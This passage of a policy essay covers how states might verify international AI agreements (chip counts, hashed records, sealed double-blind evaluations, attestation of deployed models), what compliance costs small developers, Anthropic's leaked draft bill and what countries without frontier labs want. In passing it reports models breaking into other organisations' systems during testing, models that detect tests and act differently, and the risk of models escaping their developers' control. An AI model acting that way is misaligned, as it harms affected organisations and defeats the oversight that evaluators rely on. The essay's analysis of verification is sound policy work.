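| Conditional safety treaty | Members get no automatic right to approved models, and a pause delays new ones for everyone | Public evaluators examine every model above the threshold and can trigger a pause |
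| Ban on superintelligence | People can keep existing models, but nobody gets models beyond the limit | Nobody has to trust a developer's claim that its superintelligence is safe, but everyone has to trust inspectors to find hidden projects |

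## How one country could check another's developers

Suppose a company in California says that its new model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, and Kenya's government wants to check this before its hospitals use the model. The model runs on servers abroad, and the company will not hand over the weights or explain how it trained them. An agreement between the two governments could give Kenya the right to have the claim checked, but someone would still have to find a way to check it that both sides can trust.

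This problem is harder for rivals such as the United States and China, because neither would give the other's engineers free access to its data centres.

### Secrets on both sides

To show that it is keeping an agreement, a state has to reveal information that an adversary may be able to use. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led by researchers at Oxford, calls this the transparency-security trade-off. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about Iraq's security services to attack his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection system, partly because inspectors might have learned the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology companies. A list of where a country keeps its AI chips would help inspectors, but an adversary could also use it to plan a bombing of those sites.

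The trade-off gets worse as an inspection reveals more irrelevant information along with the relevant part. An inspection that revealed only whether a state was complying would not weaken that state's security. Much of the research on checking AI is therefore about how to answer one narrow question without exposing anything else.

### Proving that something did not happen

A state can prove that it has a powerful model by demonstrating it, but it cannot as easily prove that it is not training one in secret. Even if it opens every declared data centre to inspectors, they may still wonder whether it has others.

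Inspectors can reduce this doubt by counting something the state has in limited supply, such as chips. Suppose a country has a million AI chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Even if inspectors account for 97% of them, the other 30,000 could secretly complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in about 96 days. If inspectors account for 99.9%, the remaining 1,000 chips would need about eight years.

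The calculation also depends on a million being the right total. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the search for hidden data centres as a separate task from checking the known ones. The search is easier because one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI*. Inspectors could start counting chips at its factories and keep a register of who owns each one, although smugglers or a secret factory could make the register incomplete.

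A ban on certain kinds of research would give inspectors fewer things to count. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking such a ban. It notes that researchers need computing power to test their ideas and that few people can currently advance the frontier, so inspectors would still know to start with computing power and those few people.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of the many proposals for checking compliance. One of the eight lists about a hundred separate policies. The table groups the main methods.

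| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How someone could cheat | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Lists of data centres, chips and large training runs | Specific claims that others can check | Leave something out | Yes |
| Visits | Access to buildings and equipment | A count of the chips and a plan of their connections | Hide a site, or change the equipment afterwards | Yes, but not often enough to cover every chip |
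| Interviews and whistleblowers | What staff know | Leads on hidden work or false records | Use a small, loyal team, or intimidate staff | Yes, but nobody knows how reliably |
| Records of chip use | Logs, power readings and samples of past work | Evidence that declared work accounts for the chips' time | Falsify records or tamper with equipment | Only in part, and rivals would need further research |
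| Monitoring of data centres | Fingerprints of the data that enters and leaves | Evidence that the results of undeclared work did not leave | Use a connection that nobody monitors | No, the most complete designs still need building and testing |
| Sealed tests | A model and a set of test questions | The test result | Tamper with the hardware, or submit a different model | Yes for a small model, if the two sides cooperate |

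### Declarations, visits and witnesses

Declarations give inspectors something definite to check. Under one approach in the UN brief, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company would check for that notification before supplying the computing power. To hide a large training run, a developer would then have to deceive its supplier too, rent computers in a country outside the system, or own the data centre.

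Governments can also look for omissions without anyone's permission. Satellites can reveal a large undeclared building, but not what the computers inside are doing. Spies may find out more, but publishing their evidence risks exposing the source.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's missile sites, is a good precedent for visits to data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that data centres should be easier to open than missile bases, because a visitor would see little except the building, the machines and the cables. That makes visits acceptable to the host, but it also limits what inspectors can learn, because a room of chips looks much the same whether it is training a banned model or answering customers' questions. And because the world has millions of AI chips, inspectors would have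 to rely on random checks after a first full inspection, and return when the owner replaced equipment.

People who work on a model know far more about it than a visiting inspector can see. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors listed by OpenAI for GPT-4 and 1,254 listed by Google for its first Gemini models. They think whistleblower programmes could start soon, with anonymous reports, financial rewards and regular meetings between staff and inspectors. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies. The Oxford report is more doubtful about relying on staff when the stakes are high, because a state could keep inspectors away from anyone who had seen a violation, or give the secret work only to people it trusted.

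Both views seem right for different countries. An engineer in California can leave, hire a lawyer and talk to a newspaper, while an engineer on a secret military project in an authoritarian state may not dare to. In any country, though, a secret project will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research, so a leak will become less likely.

### Chip records and data-centre monitors

To check how the chips have been used, inspectors need records that the developer cannot change without being detected. Most designs use a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, which is a short string of characters that a public formula computes from a file. The same file always produces the same string, and changing even one digit produces a completely different one. In practice, nobody can reconstruct the file from the string or make a different file with the same string.

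A developer can therefore give inspectors fingerprints of its records without revealing the records themselves. Later, the inspectors pick some fingerprints at random. The developer has to send the matching records to a secure facility, where computers check that they fit the fingerprints and rerun the work. If the developer has falsified a share *p* of its records and the inspectors check *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one false record is

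1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With 3,200 checks, inspectors have a 96% chance of catching a developer that falsified one record in a thousand, however many records there are. This makes it practical to check even a huge data centre, but the checks cover only recorded work. To look for unrecorded work, inspectors could measure the electricity the chips use and compare it with what the declared work should have needed.

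*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that would fingerprint all data entering and leaving a data centre. Inspectors would receive only the fingerprints, and a passive splitter in the optical cable would give the developer a copy of everything they received. The developer could then confirm that no secrets were leaking, and neither side would have to trust a processor made by the other.

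The device is meant to stop a developer from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work. It would not stop the work itself, and some information could still leak out in a model's ordinary answers. It also depends on guards to make sure the building has no other connection. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested a full version. They expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months.

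Another option is to build the monitoring into the chips, which could reveal more about how the developer uses them. But new features would take several years to reach enough of the world's chips. Nobody can fully inspect a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a government could never be sure that a rival's chips contained only what the design showed. Separate devices can use older and simpler technology, and the Oxford report estimates that engineers could have them ready in as little as several months. Installing them would be a large job because precise measurements might require one device for every chip.

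### Tests in a sealed environment

Until recently, an outside test of a private model required one side to give up a secret. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that either the evaluator gave the developer its questions, which could end up in the next model's training, or the developer gave the evaluator its weights.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, in which neither side had to reveal its secrets to the other. Singapore's AI Safety Institute asked the model private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, asked it unpublished questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class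 AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the answers. Anthropic and Britain's AISI had tried the method in 2024, but only with a public model and public data, so neither risked exposing a secret.

The method uses chips that encrypt everything in their memory, so even the owner of the computer cannot read it. Each chip also holds a secret key from its manufacturer, which it uses to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Both sides check the signed fingerprint to confirm that this is the software they agreed on. Google then sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions. The model answers inside the sealed environment, the result goes to whoever the two sides have chosen, and the environment shuts down.

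This result is promising for cross-border checks because a government institute tested a foreign company's private model and both kept their secrets. But *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges how much trust the test still required. The protection assumes that the cloud company and the chip maker do not work together to break it. In this test, Google was the cloud company and also owned the model, and its own services signed and verified the software's certificate. Google also kept some of its code hidden, because rewriting it in a form the evaluators could check would have been too much work.

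AVERI accepted this arrangement, which was reasonable for a first trial with a cooperative company, but a rival government probably would not. Even with a better arrangement, the developer or its government might have physical control of the machines, and Intel (2025) says its chips' protection does not cover certain physical attacks. The UN board also thinks this kind of protection would probably not stop every state. Two rivals could instead build and guard a neutral data centre together, but they would first have to agree on its location, its equipment and who may enter.

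Another limit is that the pilot used a single chip, while the largest models need many working together. Trask and colleagues have not yet extended the method to models of that size. The encryption is a smaller problem, since it adds less than 5% to the computing needed. Most of the delay now comes from legal agreements and people reviewing each other's code. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on such tests to inform voluntary standards, which could shorten the process.

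A sealed test also does not stop a developer from submitting many versions of a model and publicising the best score. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that one leading developer tried 27 private versions on a public leaderboard and published the top scorer. An evaluator could discourage this by recording the fingerprint of every version it tests. The same record would help to check whether the version customers use is the one that passed.

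### Is the model tested the model deployed?

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a way to check that the model people are using is the one that was tested. If AISI tested the Californian company's model, for example, Kenya's health ministry could use this method to check that its hospitals get the same one.

The company loads the weights into a sealed environment, and AISI loads its test. Software there computes a fingerprint of the weights, which might begin 7c1e, and another of the test. It then runs the test, signs a statement that the model with fingerprint 7c1e received a particular score on that test, and publishes the statement in a public log.

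When the company later serves the hospitals, it loads the model into another sealed environment. The software computes the fingerprint again and stops if it does not match the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed certificate that the hospital's own software can check.

The second measurement is essential because a fingerprint emailed by the company would not prove to Kenya which model was answering the hospitals. The computer that produces the answers has to measure the weights it is using.

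Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with a compressed version of a small open model. It produced about two tokens (short pieces of text) a second, while the uncompressed model produced 202 on an ordinary graphics chip without the protection. The prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the unprotected model. Much of that difference arose because the prototype could not use graphics chips. The Google pilot used one, so the cost of checking every answer may now be much lower, at least for small models.

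A matching fingerprint shows that two sets of weights are identical, but not that they are safe. The score logged beside the fingerprint is only as informative as AISI's test. The fingerprint also changes if the company compresses the model to save money. A sealed environment could certify that the compressed version came from the original, but that would not guarantee that the two behave alike.

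A match also does not show that the same safeguards are switched on, because classifiers and account monitoring are separate from the weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so their fingerprints could be identical even though their safeguards differ. During the eleven months when Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers were not running on contractors' chats, an inspector could have compared the weights every day without detecting the lapse.

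Inspectors could fingerprint a model's safeguards as well as its weights. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that publishes a list of approved versions of the model, its supporting software and its standing instructions. If such a list also included the classifiers and their settings, Kenya could confirm that the tested safeguards were in place. But developers also need to update safeguards quickly, and a strict check would have rejected the new classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 until someone approved it. Fingerprints also can't show whether the company's staff are reading the alerts from account monitoring.

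### Which safety claims inspectors can reach

These methods work much better for checking how much computing a developer has used than for checking how a model is likely to behave. The UN board says that even developers find many properties of their own models difficult to verify, and that current tools for studying a model's inner workings cannot reliably verify those properties for anyone else.

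Under the 1987 treaty, inspectors could measure the neutrons coming from a missile to tell which type it was. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that any trained expert could check such a measurement against an objective standard, but that there is no comparable way to detect the harm an AI system might cause.

If a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability, a sealed test can show Kenya that the score is genuine, but Kenya would still have to judge whether the test drew out the model's full ability. If the claim is about safeguards, Kenya's experts could try to break them, and fingerprints could show that the hospitals get the same safeguards the experts tested.

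Claims about behaviour are harder to check, because a model that can detect tests may also detect one in a sealed environment. It is also hard to confirm that nobody has stolen the weights, because inspectors can review the developer's security but cannot search everywhere for copies.

A rule against training runs above 10²⁶ operations is much easier to verify than a rule against models with hidden objectives, though hidden objectives are closer to what people fear. Baker and colleagues warn that states could confirm that a developer had fully followed a technical rule and still not know whether the rule made anyone safer.

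Experts disagree about how soon states could check even the technical rules. According to the Oxford report, states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. Estimates from the UN board's experts for checks built into hardware ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) divides audits into four levels. The lowest is possible now and costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, but the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust and would miss deliberate concealment. The highest, which the paper calls "treaty-grade", is meant to catch a determined cheat. It appeared infeasible in January 2026, but according to the paper it might be possible by late 2027 if large investments began soon.

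Declarations, visits and sealed tests of smaller models could already help countries that broadly trust each other. Kenya could use these without waiting for stronger assurance if its main worry is that a company might be careless or exaggerate. The United States and China would each have to assume that the other might tamper with the chips, so they need the methods that are furthest from ready.

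## Objections that a regime would favour incumbents and leading states

An international regime would give somebody the power to decide which models other people may build, publish or use. Critics fear that incumbent companies would benefit most because they can afford to follow the rules and would help to write them. Others fear that the United States and China would use a regime to keep everyone else dependent on them. Either problem could occur without the other. The cost of complying with a treaty could bankrupt small developers even if a hundred states ran it as equals, and the United States could still choose who gets the best models under a treaty that cost developers nothing.

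### What safety rules cost a small developer

Much of the cost of supporting a safety claim does not depend on the developer's size. A company needs testers, secure computers, lawyers and an outside auditor whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If this assurance costs $10 million, it adds up to 1% of a $1 billion programme, which investors would hardly notice, but half of a $20 million programme, which might persuade the founders not to start.

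Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* argues that regulation could favour the companies whose chief executives joined the G7 leaders in June 2026, because complicated rules could keep new companies out even if those rules reduce risk. The article adds that the companies' interest in shaping the rules does not make their warnings false.

The size of the problem depends on how thorough the check is and how often a developer has to repeat it. The first row of the table uses the upper estimate for the most basic audit in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The other two rows use the invented figure of $10 million.

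| What the developer pays for | Share of a $1 billion programme | Share of a $20 million programme |
|---|---|---|
| One basic outside audit ($0.6 million) | 0.06% | 3% |
| One full assessment ($10 million) | 1% | 50% |
| Ten separate national assessments ($100 million) | 10% | 500% |

If ten countries each demand their own full assessment at $10 million, a large company pays for all ten and sells everywhere, while a small one gives up or stays in one market. If the ten accept a single result, each company pays $10 million once. Fixed costs are therefore an objection to any safety rules, and an international agreement could reduce them.

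Limits on open weights would hurt some companies more than any fee, because they would ban those companies' product. They would also remove much cheaper competitors. In AISI's comparison on simple cyber tasks, DeepSeek's open model cost about a forty-fifth as much as Anthropic's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that some social media users suspect Anthropic's regulatory strategy puts open-source rivals at a disadvantage. Anthropic would certainly gain from such limits, but they could still be justified, because nobody can recall a dangerous model's weights once they are released.

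### Howard's warning

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made a more radical objection in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to a white paper on regulating frontier models. He pointed out that many of the white paper's authors had connections to OpenAI and Google.

Howard argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, such as a computer or a pen, will never be used to do harm. To prevent misuse of a general-purpose model, a regulator would have to stop people from using it directly and let them have only a restricted service such as ChatGPT. But the company's own staff would still have the full model and could do far more with it than customers could. If AI became powerful enough, this small group would become powerful too. Everyone else who wanted power would try to steal the model, train their own, or get into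 a senior position at the company or the licensing board. Howard thought that such a board might become the most powerful group in the world, and that the industry could easily capture it.

Howard would instead regulate what people do with models. Users would be liable for the harm they cause and would have to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. Governments would secure equipment such as DNA printers, which could help someone make a pathogen. Open models would let many more experts work on defences.

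Some of the concentration Howard feared has happened without a licensing board, since Anthropic decided on its own to reserve Mythos 5 for about 200 partners. Howard also expected that any large company could get round the restrictions by training its own model for $100 million or so. If that cost has grown as fast as the cost of staying at the frontier, by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, it is now roughly $1 billion to $7 billion. The upper figure is as much as the annual revenue of the company Howard gave as an example of one that could comfortably afford $100 million.

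High costs have kept most competitors out without regulators restricting entry. That weakens the claim that licensing would be the main cause of concentration. It also means a licensing board would start with very few companies to license, all rich enough to lobby it.

Open weights have had the opposite effect. Moonshot and others publish the weights of their models, so anyone with enough chips can run a model about three months behind the best hosted ones in general ability. A regime that stopped such releases would bring the world closer to the one Howard described.

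Howard's alternative, regulating only use, looks weaker than it did in 2023. Howard argued that developing a model cannot do harm because a model does nothing until someone uses it. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems while the companies were testing them. Testing is a kind of use, so these incidents do not refute Howard's principle, but a regulator would have to supervise work inside the developer's laboratory to apply it. Liability is also unlikely to deter an anonymous attacker in another country. Stronger defences would help under any regulatory system, although Anthropic's Glasswing partners found software flaws faster than people could fix them.

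### The bill that Anthropic circulated

Critics of regulation usually suspect large companies of wanting rules that only they can afford. Safety advocates made nearly the opposite accusation against Anthropic in October 2026, after Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. They called the bill too weak.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order, and no other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent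 risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the result.

The main rival to Anthropic's draft bill is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, finds Anthropic's version much weaker. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators could certify themselves, so Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". Both bills would override state laws such as California's SB 53, but Anthropic's would also bar the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for evaluators or defining a safe model. If the rules proved too loose, only Congress could tighten them. However, Hashim credits Anthropic's draft with better provisions on company security, escaped models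 and automated AI research.

Under the draft, judges would give no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require them to consider the harm from leaving the model available. In the terms of the release rule, judges would have to weigh *B*, the benefit lost by withholding a model, but not *H*, the harm from releasing a dangerous one. A defender of the draft could reply that *H* already counts, because the court can act only if the danger passes the threshold, but the instructions would not make judges treat a risk to 50,000 people differently from a risk to 51.

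Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, wrote in reply to critics that the company's draft bill translated its published proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything it wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. EconoTimes reports that on 7 December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the team had gone beyond its task and admitted he had not read the draft. Amodei still wants Congress to regulate every frontier company, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that these proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

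The draft does not look like an attempt to shut out small rivals, because they would also benefit from cheap audits. Hashim thinks Anthropic was protecting itself from a capricious administration, and the text fits that explanation better. In June the government had cut off Anthropic's foreign customers by letter. If the draft's limits had covered that order, the Commerce Department would have had to convince a judge first. The provisions that would make a dangerous model harder to stop would therefore also have made access more reliable, which would have helped foreign hospitals as well as Anthropic.

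The leaked draft shows that a company can ask for regulation and still propose rules that are lenient towards it, though one draft cannot show how much influence companies have over AI law in general. Anthropic agreed to changes only after the public had seen the text. Governments often negotiate treaties in private, so a similar proposal might meet much less resistance in treaty talks.

### Can the rules spare small developers?

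Lawmakers could exempt small programmes. If the rules applied only to programmes with budgets of at least $200 million, a $20 million programme would pay nothing, and a $10 million assessment would never cost anyone more than 5% of its budget. But a newcomer at the threshold would pay five times the share of its budget that a $1 billion programme would, just as it became a serious competitor. EconoTimes reports that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, made a similar complaint about a proposed computation threshold. An exemption also becomes riskier as training gets cheaper, because small programmes can then build more dangerous models. Exemptions protect university laboratories and start-ups well, but companies trying to catch up with the leaders would still face much of the disadvantage.

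Public funding would deal with the cost more directly. Suppose a public institute tests both programmes in the example, at $10 million each, and charges each developer 2% of its budget. The large one pays $20 million and the small one $0.4 million, which covers both tests. The small company would still have to pay for its own security staff and lawyers, but the test would no longer put it at a disadvantage. But the large company would then provide 98% of the money and may expect the institute to test its models first. Evaluators are scarce, so an early place in the queue could be worth more than the fee. A law that set the charge and the order of testing would limit this influence.

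Another option is to regulate companies instead of individual models. A regulator would examine a company's precautions once a year, including those for models it uses only internally, and would not need a new assessment after every update. However, this approach saves incumbents the most money. If each assessment costs $10 million, a company with five models a year saves $40 million by paying for one assessment instead of five, while a company with a single model saves nothing. Regulators could limit the rules to large companies, but then a small company could publish the weights of a dangerous model without any check.

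None of this helps a developer whose business depends on publishing weights if a regime prohibits their release. A compromise would be to let it publish once hosted models of similar ability had been on sale for, say, six months, which would give defenders a head start. The best open models are now about three months behind closed ones, so the rule would delay some releases by roughly another three months. It would also guarantee closed developers a six-month lead, which is much of what critics object to.

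### Access that another country can close

The June 2026 order made dependence on the United States a practical problem for countries that had treated it as a distant possibility. In *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies*, published in Pakistan's Express Tribune, Ahmad (2026) compares American offers of AI to President Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace programme, under which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology with countries that accepted its oversight. Pakistan later faced decades of American sanctions over its own nuclear programme, and Ahmad describes the shared expertise as "leased, with the lessor retaining the right of eviction".

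Ahmad expects the same from AI. A Pakistani university or a Nigerian financial company that builds on an American model holds only a licence, and "the license can be pulled". American rules on chip exports have also been too unpredictable for a university or health ministry to make a ten-year plan around them. The US government banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and within months allowed them again in return for a payment.

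A club of trusted allies would protect its members better than no arrangement at all, but it would leave out most of the world. After the June order, G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the most powerful American models. In Al Majalla's view, this would create ranks even among Western countries, with broad access for one ally, limited access for another and none for a third. The United States would decide which countries belonged in each rank. The White House's technology chief, Michael Kratsios, has also rejected multilateral governance in favour of bilateral deals, according to Ahmad. Small countries would have little to bargain with in such deals.

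Nuclear-style bargains are also a problem because they fix which countries may build the technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. A similar AI treaty signed today might recognise only the United States and China. India never joined the nuclear treaty. Its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the UN in September 2026 that India believes in "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem", including with its own models.

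The right to train frontier models may matter even to countries that cannot afford to do so now. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) considers complete independence in AI unrealistic for most nations, although they need not depend on the United States or China. But if the cost of training a model to a fixed level keeps falling tenfold every two years, a country that cannot afford today's frontier model could build an equivalent in four years at a hundredth of the cost, unless it had signed a treaty that prohibited it.

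### What countries without frontier developers ask for

Officials from non-Western countries do not all want the same thing. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects their statements from the UN's September meetings.

Several countries asked to help make the rules. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, called for "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said that "Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules" and connected this to the continent's critical minerals. The Democratic Republic of Congo also linked AI infrastructure to its minerals, including cobalt. Such minerals may give these African countries more bargaining power than their lack of AI companies suggests.

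Others worried more about whether they would get the technology at all. The Congolese prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, warned that "the digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide" and supported a fund to help countries build skills. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access.

Nigeria objected to an approach that puts risk first. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," said its vice president, Kashim Shettima. President Javier Milei of Argentina went further and opposed any regulation in advance, arguing that it gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". His objection would apply even to a regime in which every country had an equal vote.

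Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Mithun MK makes a similar argument for India in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (2026), an article about a summit of large emerging economies. The article supports a temporary, verifiable pause, with independent evaluators inside the companies, as long as American and Chinese companies cannot use the pause to preserve their lead. It also calls for countries without leading laboratories to have a say. Analysts CNA interviewed for *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) thought spreading the use of AI was a more immediate concern for India than a slowdown.

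Most of these officials want more influence or more access, and an international regime could in principle provide both, so their statements are not a rejection of international rules. The officials also speak for governments, which may have interests of their own. A government that wins guaranteed access for its ministries, for example, may still keep the same models from its critics.

### China's offer

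China presents itself as the answer to these complaints. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping announced the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), with 29 founding members, and called for "a just and equitable system for global AI governance". According to Ahmad, Chinese leaders describe AI as a public good and computing power as something to share. In September Xi proposed that the BRICS countries cooperate on open-source AI.

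The Chinese-led 2025 report from the World Internet Conference, which is not an official statement of policy, calls for a UN-centred system. It also argues that export controls have not effectively stopped AI from spreading and may weaken the technological lead of the countries that impose them.

The most valuable part of China's offer is probably the open weights that its companies already publish, because the Chinese government could not switch off copies running in other countries. The rest is modest so far. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, which is fewer than ten a year each when shared among more than a hundred countries. China could also stop its companies from publishing their next models, which would leave the countries that rely on them behind.

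WAICO has its headquarters in Shanghai, so a country that joins because it worries about American control might come under Chinese influence instead. India stayed out, possibly because of security concerns and its other alliances, according to The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026). Whitehead's *South Africa Will Not Pick a Side* (2026) reports that South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, has said the country will not align with either power.

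### Who heard first about the cryptographic weaknesses

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". The weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. They are not publishing their methods.

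Talks with the NSA and CAISI about the models' progress began in the summer, according to an Axios report summarised in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026). American officials may therefore have had months to prepare before the NSA's public warning on 2 December. Banks and ministries in other countries rely on much of the same cryptography, and the NSA also spies abroad.

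Telling every government at once would have been risky, since a single leak could have given attackers the method. But a government can start replacing its old cryptography without knowing the method. A regime could require developers to give every member the same warning on the same day and share the details only with a small technical group. The members would then have to agree on who belonged to that group, and the United States would almost certainly insist on a place.

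### Guarantees, votes, testing centres and shared compute

A regime could guarantee access by requiring countries to give 30 days' notice before cutting off a model. The June ban lasted 18 days, so such a rule might have prevented it. But 30 days is far too long if attackers have a working universal jailbreak, and the rule would therefore need an emergency exception. Washington would have claimed that exception in June. Judges from several member countries could review such a claim within days, but they could not make the US government obey. The problem would then be who could punish a government that broke its promise to keep access open. Members could avoid this problem only by keeping their own copies of the weights, which would add costs and a risk of theft.

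Votes would give dependent countries some influence over the rules. But if a hundred members had one vote each and decisions needed only a simple majority, the 98 countries without frontier developers could always outvote the United States and China, which would then leave. The regime could instead require a majority of all members as well as the agreement of the United States and China.

Each side could then block a change, so the default when they disagree would matter a lot. A rule that access continues unless both sides vote to end it would protect customers, but a rule that every new model needs a vote before release would let either producer keep the other's models off the market.

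Regional testing centres would let countries share scarce specialists and choose their own questions. An African centre could test how a model's safeguards work in Hausa or Swahili, which a British institute may not consider urgent. Singapore's sealed test of a small Google model shows that a centre would not need to see the weights, though it would still need the developer's cooperation. A centre representing a market of more than a billion people could demand that cooperation more effectively than a single government could, but it could not stop the US government from withdrawing a model that had passed.

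Shared compute would make countries less dependent on hosted models, because they could run open weights on their own machines. *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the UN Development Programme and the GSMA, which represents mobile phone operators, have agreed to work on this in Africa. But the machines need advanced chips, and Al Majalla points out that even Europe's planned computing centres will probably need chips from American companies such as Nvidia or factories in places such as Taiwan. A country would then depend on a supplier of chips instead of a supplier of models. That is an improvement, because a chip already in Nairobi keeps working after a new export ban, although it cannot keep up with the frontier for long.

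### Compared with having no regime

Much of what critics fear from a regime already happens without one. Anthropic chooses who may use Mythos 5. The NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, according to the Axios report, and the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several. The administration also asked the companies to pause work on breaking encryption. Jim VandeHei, who wrote the report, compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. Foreign customers have no vote in these decisions and may never hear of them.

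Dependent countries should therefore compare a proposed regime with this arrangement, not with free access for everyone. Even rules written mainly in Washington and Beijing could be an improvement if they required governments to publish their reasons and give notice.

A regime could also leave these countries worse off. At present, if either the United States or China refuses them access, they can turn to the other. Munga (2026) says in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that African developers choose models for practical reasons of affordability, access and agency, which gives both powers a reason to compete for them. If the two agreed on common terms of access, a country that could not meet them would lose that alternative. Limits on training or open weights would also close off routes to independence that are expensive but legal today.

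An agreement to share test results and explain withdrawals carries little risk of favouring incumbents and leading states, so a country without frontier developers could sensibly accept one without much in return. If a treaty would require that country to give up building or downloading advanced models, the country has good reason to insist on a vote and a secure supply before it signs.

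## What governments have agreed so far

By early December 2026, nine governments had agreed to publish some of their AI test results. They signed no commitment to keep supplying a model, or to explain themselves before cutting one off. Governments' promises are spread across declarations, a chair's statement and bilateral partnerships, and nobody can enforce them.

### The G7

The leaders of the G7 met in Évian in June, days after the US order had cut off Fable 5's foreign users. They discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let approved countries or companies use advanced American models to strengthen their cyberdefences. Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that President Macron of France expected progress within weeks, but that the leaders' joint statement asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier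 AI could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

Washington lifted the order on 30 June, which removed much of the urgency. Foreign customers regained access to the models, but with no assurance of keeping it. According to an August commentary from Uppsala University (2026), Europe's strongest cyber capability still came from a private company under a foreign government's licence, "revocable at that government's discretion".

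The scheme may have continued in private talks, but there is no sign of it in the G7's next statement on frontier AI, from an online meeting of digital ministers on 20 October. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the statement in detail, based on the Japanese government's translation. France issued it as a chair's statement, which records a discussion under the host's name and commits the other members to less than a joint declaration would.

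According to that account, the ministers saw a need for G7 members to coordinate how they identify risks and share information about incidents. They also discussed precautions developers could take at every stage, including before release. They wanted to draw on existing organisations and on voluntary cooperation with developers and independent experts, and did not propose a new testing body.
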